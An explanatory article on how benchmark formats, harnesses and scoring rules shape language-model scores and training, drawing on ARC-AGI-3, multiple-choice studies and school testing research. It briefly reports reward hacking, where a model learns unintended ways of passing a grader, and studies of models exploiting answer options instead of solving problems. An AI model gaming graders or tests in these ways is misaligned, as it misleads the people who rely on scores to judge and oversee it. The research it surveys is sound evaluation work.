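# How the format of AI benchmarks shapes what models learn

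## Benchmarks, formats and the routes by which they reach training

In machine learning, a benchmark is a standardised test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring a system's responses. Anyone can run two systems on the same benchmark and compare their scores. Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with their releases. One well-known benchmark is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

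Benchmarks are older than language models. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, dates their beginnings to the late 1950s in an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He describes a simple procedure in which researchers divide their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the training set, and rank the resulting systems on the test set.

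Benchmark results can affect both funding and which methods gain acceptance. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, recalls a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which the leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods. Their poor results helped cause a long funding shortage. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of the field that a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best score on a relevant benchmark. Researchers and companies therefore work hard to raise scores, and what raises a score depends on the benchmark's design.

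### Format, scoring rule and grader

A benchmark's format is the form of its questions and of the answers it accepts. The scoring rule sets the points for right, wrong and partly right answers, and for leaving a question unanswered. The grader is whatever assigns the score: an answer key, a program, a person or another language model.

A multiple-choice question about the cause of Earth's seasons might offer four options: the Earth's distance from the Sun, the tilt of its axis, the pull of the Moon and changes in the Sun's output. The model returns a letter, which is scored against an answer key. Random guessing gives the right answer one time in four. A model that has learned only that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January can rule out the first option and raise its odds to one in three, without being able to explain the seasons.

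As a short-answer question, the same item has no options, and the model has to produce "the tilt of the Earth's axis" or something equivalent. Blind guessing earns almost no points. Grading is harder, because the grader must decide whether "axial tilt" or "obliquity" matches the reference answer. A program that compares the two texts letter by letter will reject both.

An essay question requires a full explanation. The grader, a person or a model, might use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points: three for naming the tilt, three for the angle at which sunlight strikes the ground, two for the opposite seasons of the two hemispheres, and two for dismissing distance from the Sun. The phrase that earned full marks as a short answer would earn only three of these ten points. Length and fluency can also influence the grader, which they can't do when the answer is a letter.

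Examiners can change the scoring rule without changing the format. If a four-option question gives one point for a right answer and deducts a third of a point for a wrong one, a blind guess has an expected score of ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0, so a model that would otherwise guess blindly loses nothing on average by declining to answer. Examiners can also keep the questions and the points but have a human grade the answers instead of a string-matching program.

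### One model and two harnesses

How a benchmark is presented to a model can change its score substantially, even when the tasks and scoring stay the same. A recent example involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. A program called a harness connects the model to the game. It shows the model the game's current state, passes the model's move back to the game, and determines what remains in the model's context for the next turn.

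Two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra appeared together on September 3, 2026, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and under it Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations into summaries, a technique called compaction.

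The two headline figures come from different settings of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through before it acts. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

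At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 to 80 points higher through the adapter than through the Standard harness. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 34 points higher through the adapter than it did at maximum effort through the Standard harness.

OpenAI had offered an explanation in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its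 own product and had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later measurements of Astra are consistent with its findings.

The right figure depends on the purpose. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to test every developer's model through the same minimal interface. It holds that a future general intelligence ought to succeed under those conditions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2022 project that ran many models through many tests, followed the same principle that a fair comparison requires control over how tasks are presented to each model. OpenAI recommends the settings that its customers use. It adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the adapter presents the games in a form closer to the one used in training. That may account for part of the gap, but the adapter also gives the model a better memory, and the published scores can't be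 used to tell how much each factor contributes.

Readers who overlook which harness produced a score can draw the wrong comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol.

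### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model by changing its parameters in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that follows a little more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but may respond to a question with more questions, as a web page might.

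In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The model learns how to respond from these examples, and often some of their content.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts and does not need example answers to imitate. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more probable. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check may compare a final number with a known solution or run code against tests. A benchmark's grader does the same kind of checking, so developers can use it in training with little change.

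One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of *G* attempts, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable. If the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If two attempts were right, the advantages would be +1 for those and −1 for the others. If all four are right or all four are wrong,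 every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so useful questions are ones the model gets right sometimes but not always.

The scoring rule directly affects this calculation. If a rubric gives the four attempts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training encourages the second-best attempt. With a pass mark of 0.7 and no partial credit, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and training discourages the second-best attempt as strongly as the worst one. In the basic version of GRPO with a reward for the final outcome, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training encourages a faulty step that precedes a correct answer as much as a sound one.

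### From the benchmark to the model

A benchmark can influence a model even if none of the test questions enter the training data. This influence can begin when developers choose pretraining data. They train small trial models on different mixtures of web pages, code and textbooks, compare their benchmark scores, and use the highest-scoring mixture for the expensive full-scale run. If the benchmark consists of school-style questions, this process will tend to favor text that resembles school material.

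Developers can also collect or generate questions that look like the benchmark's, with the same number of options or the same style of worked solution, and add them to fine-tuning or to the last part of pretraining. Researchers call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination, in which the actual test items appear in the training data.

Reinforcement learning is a more direct route, because a developer can train the model on the benchmark's type of question and use its grader to assign reward. The model then learns whatever the grader rewards, which sometimes includes ways of passing the check that the grader's designers never intended. This is known as reward hacking.

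The last route is selection, which needs no training on test-like material. A training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments, and a developer may also try several training recipes before choosing what to release. Picking the version with the highest score favours whatever the benchmark rewards, but it also favours versions that scored well by luck. If ten versions would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, chance alone gives each score on a 500-question test a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores will then be, on average, about 3.4 points above the true value. Real checkpoints share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

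*Benchmarking Culture*, the written summary of a conference talk by a machine-learning researcher, treats this drift as inherent in measuring by numbers, because once people declare their metrics, "everything becomes optimization". Nathan Lambert, who writes about language-model training, says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for building meaningful benchmarks. Outsiders usually find it hard to establish how heavily a particular company relies on each route, since evaluators do not control a model's training data and often do not know what is in it.

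### Teaching to the test

Schools faced the same problem long before AI laboratories did. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what people now call Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. His examples included achievement tests. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 in the context of monetary policy, holds that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Applied to a test, Goodhart's law implies that scores will stop tracking ability, while Campbell's implies that the teaching itself will also get worse.

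Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested these ideas in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986, then switched to a different multiple-choice test and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers randomly chose third-grade classrooms and gave some of them the old test.

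The results are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for a third-grader in spring and 0.1 is one month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when the new test was introduced in 1987, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median was 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. When both tests were scored against norms of similar date, the median on the old test was 3.7, six months below the median on the new test, which the schools were now preparing for.

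Pupils might have made less effort on a test that did not count. To check, the researchers gave another group a parallel version of the current test a few weeks after the official one, and the scores were within a month of schooling of the official results. A change in the district's population could not explain the overall decline either, because the average share of minority pupils in the sampled schools had hardly changed.

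The study also bears on format. Some pupils took an alternative test that covered the same content as the current one but included open-ended questions and items with more than one right answer. Because such items are harder, the researchers first used two other districts to put the two tests on a common scale. In mathematics, the pupils still scored seven months lower on the alternative test. Other pupils, who took both conventional multiple-choice tests, also showed a gap of seven months. The two groups were different, so the match is only suggestive, but it looks as if the preparation had helped pupils with one particular test rather than with multiple-choice questions in general.

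The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had again fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the current one. Scores on the current test had barely risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

These results are preliminary and cover one grade in one district, and nobody randomly assigned schools to high or low stakes. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the claim that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the study was a quasi-experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality, which is understandable because other districts feared political trouble, but it prevents anyone from repeating the work in the same place. Lorrie Shepard, who co-wrote the study, later drew on a wider body of evidence in *The Hazards of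 High-Stakes Testing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. She wrote that teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking where tests covered only simple skills.

### What rankings can still show

Benchmarks have served machine learning very well, which is odd if measures become less reliable when people optimize for them. Hardt studies this puzzle. In his essay, he accepts all the standard complaints he lists, including gaming, narrow goals and poor transfer to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine sums up his current view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

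Hardt (2026) defends benchmarks by distinguishing scores from rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book that shares its title with the essay, he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is how they rank models. The best evidence comes from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet, the photograph-classification benchmark that dominated the 2010s, also tended to do better on other image collections, although their accuracy changed from one collection to the next. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models finished in the same order.

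Language models weaken this defence, as Hardt acknowledges. The image models in those comparisons all learned from the same training set, but language models are trained on different and mostly unknown data, so a weaker model may lead a ranking because it was trained more on that kind of task. Hardt favours giving every model the same preparation before testing. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 61 models on task-specific data before testing them on 24 benchmarks, and rankings that had conflicted across benchmarks agreed much more closely. These rankings reflect what models can do after fine-tuning, so they are more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model than to someone who will use it as released. Hardt also notes that when popular benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can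 change the order at the top.

A reliable ranking also does not establish what the models can do. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to presenting any finite set of tasks as a measure of general ability, since every dataset is specific to its content and context. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argues that a benchmark can guide progress, as a compass would, without certifying that a system is ready for use. Hardt's evidence supports using benchmarks to guide progress.

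### Three claims and the evidence for them

People who say that benchmarks shape AI may be making any of three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that a benchmark's format changes models' scores, that it changes what developers train for, or that training on a format changes what models can do outside that format.

The claim about scores is the easiest to test. A researcher can give a trained model the same tasks in two formats and compare the results without further training. ARC Prize's two harnesses come close to this design. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists "construct-irrelevant variance", or score differences caused by something other than the ability being tested, among the threats to a test's meaning. A gap between formats may be an example of this, or it may arise because the formats require different abilities, as choosing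 an explanation and writing one do.

Showing that format changes the training target requires evidence about developers: their published training recipes, the mix of data they train on, the graders they use as rewards, or a change in any of these after a benchmark becomes popular. A rising score is weak evidence by itself, because a model that has improved generally will also score higher. The school study has this limitation where it infers what teachers did from test results.

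Testing the claim about ability requires a controlled training experiment. Researchers train two copies of the same model on the same content with the same amount of computation, one copy in each format. They then test both copies in both formats and on tasks that resemble neither. If each copy improves only in the format it was trained on, it has learned the format. If one copy does better on all the tests, the training format has changed something more general, which researchers call transfer. It also helps to test the original model with a few examples in its prompt, because brief training may bring out an ability the model already had. These experiments require control over training, so outside researchers mostly run them on small models with public parameters, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

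## Multiple-choice questions: what models gain from seeing the options

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice tests in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, and later warned that they reduce learning to finding shortcuts, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Like schools, AI researchers adopted the format because grading is cheap and requires no judgement about wording.

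Multiple-choice questions are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found them in three of the four datasets in OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model and in 32% of the tasks in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. In a collection of real requests to chatbots, only 7.2% resembled multiple-choice questions.

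### How options help a solver

Options let a solver guess or rule out wrong answers, as in the question about the seasons. They also make some problems easier by letting the solver work backwards. For example, if the options for solving *x*³ − 2*x* = 21 are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a solver can try each one and find that 3 works, without knowing how to solve the equation.

The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. One school science question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the four options without the question. It correctly chose the car engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove,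 the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.

Some of the help is legitimate, because options can clarify what the examiner wants. The answer to "Where was the treaty signed?" could be a city, a country or a building, but a list of four cities shows that it should be a city. Chandak and colleagues found that many questions written for multiple choice are too vague to answer without the options. A fair comparison of formats has to leave such questions out, or the free-answer version will be harder for reasons that have little to do with ability.

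### How much guessing can explain

Suppose a model answers a fraction *p* of the questions correctly without options, and guesses blindly among *K* options whenever it doesn't know. Its expected score on the multiple-choice version is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*

With *p* at 40% and four options, the model gets 40 points from what it knows and a quarter of the remaining 60 from luck, for a total of 55%. If it scores 70%, blind guessing can't account for the last 15 points. Elimination might, because a model that ruled out two wrong options on every question it couldn't answer, then guessed, would score 40 + 60/2 = 70%.

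Raman and colleagues call this excess "exploitation" and define it as

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*K*) − *A*_FT × (*K* − 1)/*K*

where *A*_MC is the accuracy with options and *A*_FT the accuracy on free-text answers. Rearranged, *E* is the multiple-choice score minus the score that guessing predicts, so the model in the example has an *E* of 15 points.

The correction is approximate because it assumes that a model always recognizes an answer it could have produced and that the free-text grader accepts every correct answer. If the grader rejects some correct answers because of their form, *A*_FT will be too low and *E* too high.

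### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman and colleagues measured the effect on 27 language models and 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks included MMLU, its ten-option successor MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. Eleven of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before every answer. The other sixteen could answer with or without a chain of thought.

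The researchers left the content of the questions and the correct answers alone and changed only the presentation. The main conditions were:

- **No options.** The model sees the question, reasons and gives a free answer.
- **Options before reasoning.** The model sees the question and options together, reasons and chooses.
- **Options after reasoning.** The model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and has to name a letter immediately.
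- **Options only.** The model sees the options without the question.

Another variant used an option equivalent to "none of the above" to replace the correct answer in one question out of *K* and a wrong answer in the rest. This makes elimination risky because the correct answer may be missing from the options.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed questions that referred to their own options, such as those containing "which of the following". This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They graded free answers with a program, so the comparison covers only questions whose answers a program can check, such as numbers, formulas or short phrases.

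Large models gained the most from seeing the options while they reasoned. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher this way than with free answers. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, and only a model that gets nothing right on its own would gain that much. In the first version, from July 2025, most of the openly available reasoning models had a larger gap between the two scores than any non-reasoning model, even after adjusting for guessing.

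Grading errors might have caused the gap if models had often found the right answer but written it in a form the program couldn't read. To check this, the researchers added a comparison in the July version that counted a question as correct if a model got it right either as a free answer or by naming a letter after reasoning. The three largest non-reasoning models in that comparison still did better when they could reason over the options. The Qwen3 models, which can switch their reasoning off for the final choice, showed an even wider gap.

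When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores still predicted well how they would do without options. The inflation therefore seems to come mostly from what models do after seeing the options. However, it is hard to make most reasoning models finish reasoning first, because they can't simply name a letter and will reason again once they see the options.

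Adding "none of the above" as an option was a partial remedy. It narrowed the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and in the July version it lowered most reasoning models' scores by 10 to 20 points when they saw the options in a second step. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer, and was right 85% of the times it chose it. The model was therefore selective in using the new option, but it often chose a wrong answer when the right one was absent.

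More difficult wrong options did not reliably reduce exploitation, and for some models they increased it. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, adds in its summary that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading when used to diagnose its mistake.

### Answering without the question

In a more extreme test, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without the question. They then tested it the same way on questions that were not used in training. Any score above chance shows that the correct options differ detectably from the wrong ones.

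| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Attempts to repair benchmarks have had mixed results. In the original TruthfulQA, a solver could often find the correct answer by looking for the odd one out, so its creators released a second version with only one wrong option per question. Qwen3-4B still reached 83% on it. MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be harder than MMLU, added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy from the options alone rose from 39% to 41%, even though the chance level fell from 25% to 10%. The machine-written options seem to have been easier to tell apart from the correct answers, which may help explain why harder options did not reliably work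 for Raman and colleagues either.

These figures show how much information the options contain, but they don't establish that ordinary models use it. Qwen3-4B had special training for the task, and without that training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question might also not need such clues.

Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks, both with the question and with only the options. They compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning. With only the options, all the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

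The researchers then read 180 chains of thought that models had written when given only the answer options for ARC questions. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

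A high score from the options alone therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is worthless. Inferring the missing question takes knowledge of the subject, often the same knowledge the question was meant to test. The evidence is not conclusive, because a written chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and some models may have been trained on the questions. However, the chains of thought passed several standard consistency checks, and no reconstructed question matched the original word for word. Even so, deducing the answer from four options is weaker evidence of ability than producing it unaided, and a user who asks an ordinary question won't supply the options.

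### Letting a model compare answers

The usual practical objection to free answers is that they are hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the tested model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a different model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The grading model only has to compare the two answers, so it doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

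They measured the accuracy of each method with Scott's π, which corrects the agreement between two graders for chance:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. If two graders agree on 90% of answers and each marks half of them correct, *P*ₑ is 50% and π is 0.8. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

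The first comparison used the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check free answers by algebra. The tested model was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Agreement with the algebraic check (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as grader without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
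| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A very small model with a reference answer graded far better than a very large model without one. In 85% of the disagreements with standard multiple choice, the model chose the correct option but could not produce the answer itself. Cloze scoring, which takes the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, did worst, possibly because it allows no chain of thought.

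A grading method can get a model's average score about right while misgrading many individual problems. When the model judged each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject all the others, it scored about 50% overall, close to the 52% that answer matching gave. But π was only 0.43, because the method often gave the model credit for problems it had failed and marked it wrong on problems it had solved.

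For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can check the answers, two people graded responses from four leading models against the reference answers. They averaged more than a minute per response and used web searches and calculators. The analysis kept 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single answer. The larger matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple choice and grading without a reference answer both agreed with the human graders less well.

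The change of format also changed the models' rankings, which Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the paper, regards as the main product of benchmarks. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved up when they had to write their answers, perhaps because their developers had optimized them for conversation. Some open models fell, including a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across the models, and the best score was about 60%, so models still had plenty of room to improve on a test that had looked nearly exhausted.

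In a comparison of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it requires an additional model to grade the answers. When the models had options, they typically tried to solve the problem first. If their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or went through the options one at a time. This made their responses longer, and the added length cost more than the grading. Second attempts like these would also produce the gains that Raman and colleagues measured.

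Answer matching requires questions with a single correct answer. This requirement eliminated more than half of the original questions and shifted the remainder towards science and mathematics. It also makes the method unsuitable for translation, summaries or proofs, which have many good answers. The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Training a model against such a grader would reward these tricks if they worked. The researchers suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would arouse suspicion.

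### Safety tests can move the other way

Removing the options doesn't always lower a score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions, with and without the options. Some questions came from MMLU and other tests of knowledge, and the rest from safety benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions about a short passage, and the sycophancy questions test whether it adopts the asker's opinions. Higher scores are better, and the figures are from the October 1, 2026 version.

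| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Factual questions about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |

Guessing explains much of the difference on MMLU. For an open-ended score of 76.2%, the guessing correction gives an expected score of 76.2 + 23.8/4, or about 82%, on four-option questions. The actual score was about 3 points higher. Some of those 3 points may come from questions that make little sense without their options. When the models answered directly, removing three such questions out of 50 reduced the multiple-choice advantage from 8.8 points to 6.0.

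On the safety questions, models scored higher in the open-ended format. Gringras suggests one possible explanation, which is that a multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model the agreeable answer, while in the open-ended version the model would have to come up with it. The effect ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. On BBQ, the models scored 8.2 points higher in the open-ended format even on questions where the passage gives the answer. Vague answers might still have inflated the overall open-ended scores, since "the passage does not say" is often correct.

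The comparison has an important weakness because the grader changed along with the format. A program read the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. If that model graded leniently, it would have raised the open-ended safety scores without any change in the tested models' behaviour. An automated audit found no lenient errors, but it covered only 30 open-ended answers from one benchmark, BBQ. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole testing procedure and doesn't claim that the models are safer in one format.

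Software around a model can also change the format without the tester noticing. In his main experiment, Gringras used map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. Safety scores fell by 7.3 points overall. The copies working on the parts usually didn't receive the answer options, so the questions had become open-ended. In a smaller test on BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five models, and none of it for the fifth. Losing the options lowered scores here, but in the direct comparison of formats, scores were higher without the options. Their effect evidently depends on what else the model sees and how its answers are combined.

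### The case for multiple choice

The best defence of the format is *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024). They converted GSM8K's word problems into a multiple-choice test called GSM-MC, taking the incorrect options from wrong answers given by 60 open models. Under free-text grading, some models had lost points for reasons other than arithmetic, because they repeated themselves endlessly, wrote a computer program instead of a solution or didn't mark their final answer in the way the grading program expected.

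Scores on GSM-MC correlated strongly with scores on the original benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.86 for four-option questions, and the correlation stayed strong for every number of options from two to eight. Changing the wrong options and their order had little effect on a model's score, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point over ten versions. But the correlation dropped to 0.71 when the researchers used random numbers near the correct answer as the wrong options. One model took 7 hours to complete the original benchmark and 13 minutes to complete the multiple-choice version on the same machine.

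The models in this study answered in a single step and were scored on the letter they gave the highest probability, so they could not try each option or redo a calculation when their result was missing from the list. Raman and colleagues included the same converted versions of GSM8K and MATH in their tests but let models reason with the options in view, and the large gaps appeared in that condition. The 2024 result is a good argument for using multiple choice with models that answer immediately, but it is weak evidence about reasoning models, which can use the options as they work.

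A correlation across models can also hide disagreement about individual questions. It can be high even if every model scores 20 points more in one format, and a high correlation is more likely when the models range from very weak to strong, as these did. The MATH questions on which Chandak and colleagues found a π of only 0.26 came from the companion dataset to GSM-MC. That result concerns a single model, but it shows that multiple choice can be a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. A high correlation may therefore be enough for a rough ranking of many small models, but not for judging whether a model can solve a particular kind of problem.

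A better argument for multiple choice is that its scores are reproducible. Anyone with the answer key will give a model's chosen letter the same mark, now or in ten years. When another model grades the answers, the score depends on that grader, and a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. Chandak and colleagues answer that small models with public parameters, which anyone can keep a copy of, are now good enough for matching. The rankings in their study also stayed stable when they switched between three matching models.

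For some tasks, a usable reference answer is difficult to write. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou et al., 2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. A model could describe such an inconsistency correctly in many ways, or point out a different one that is equally real. The benchmark therefore uses four-option questions, as many recent benchmarks do, but these had the usual problem that a model could often pick the correct option without seeing any of the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 57.6% of the time, compared with 25% for chance.

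Rewriting the wrong options did not help enough, so the researchers had a language model convert every option from prose into a fixed set of labelled fields, which removed many differences in length and phrasing. Accuracy without the paper then fell to 34.0%. Careful design can evidently remove much of the information that options leak, though some remained. A model can also still use the converted options to check its work.

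In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) propose keeping multiple-choice questions where they are useful and improving them with methods from educational testing. They recommend written guidelines for question writers, scoring rules that discourage guessing and statistical methods for finding harder questions. For many purposes, they would prefer that models write and explain their answers. These reforms matter more if developers also use multiple-choice questions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that a model trained this way may learn to guess and eliminate options instead of working the problem out.

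## Base models trained on test-like data: MMLU and GSM8K

Test-like questions can shape a model during pretraining, long before reinforcement learning. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much of the apparent progress in base models comes from this source. The paper introduced the term "training on the test task", which also covers choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

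Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The pretraining text for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive trials on benchmarks. These reports are direct evidence that benchmarks influenced what developers trained for, but they don't show how much each practice raised scores.

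### Comparing models at equal compute

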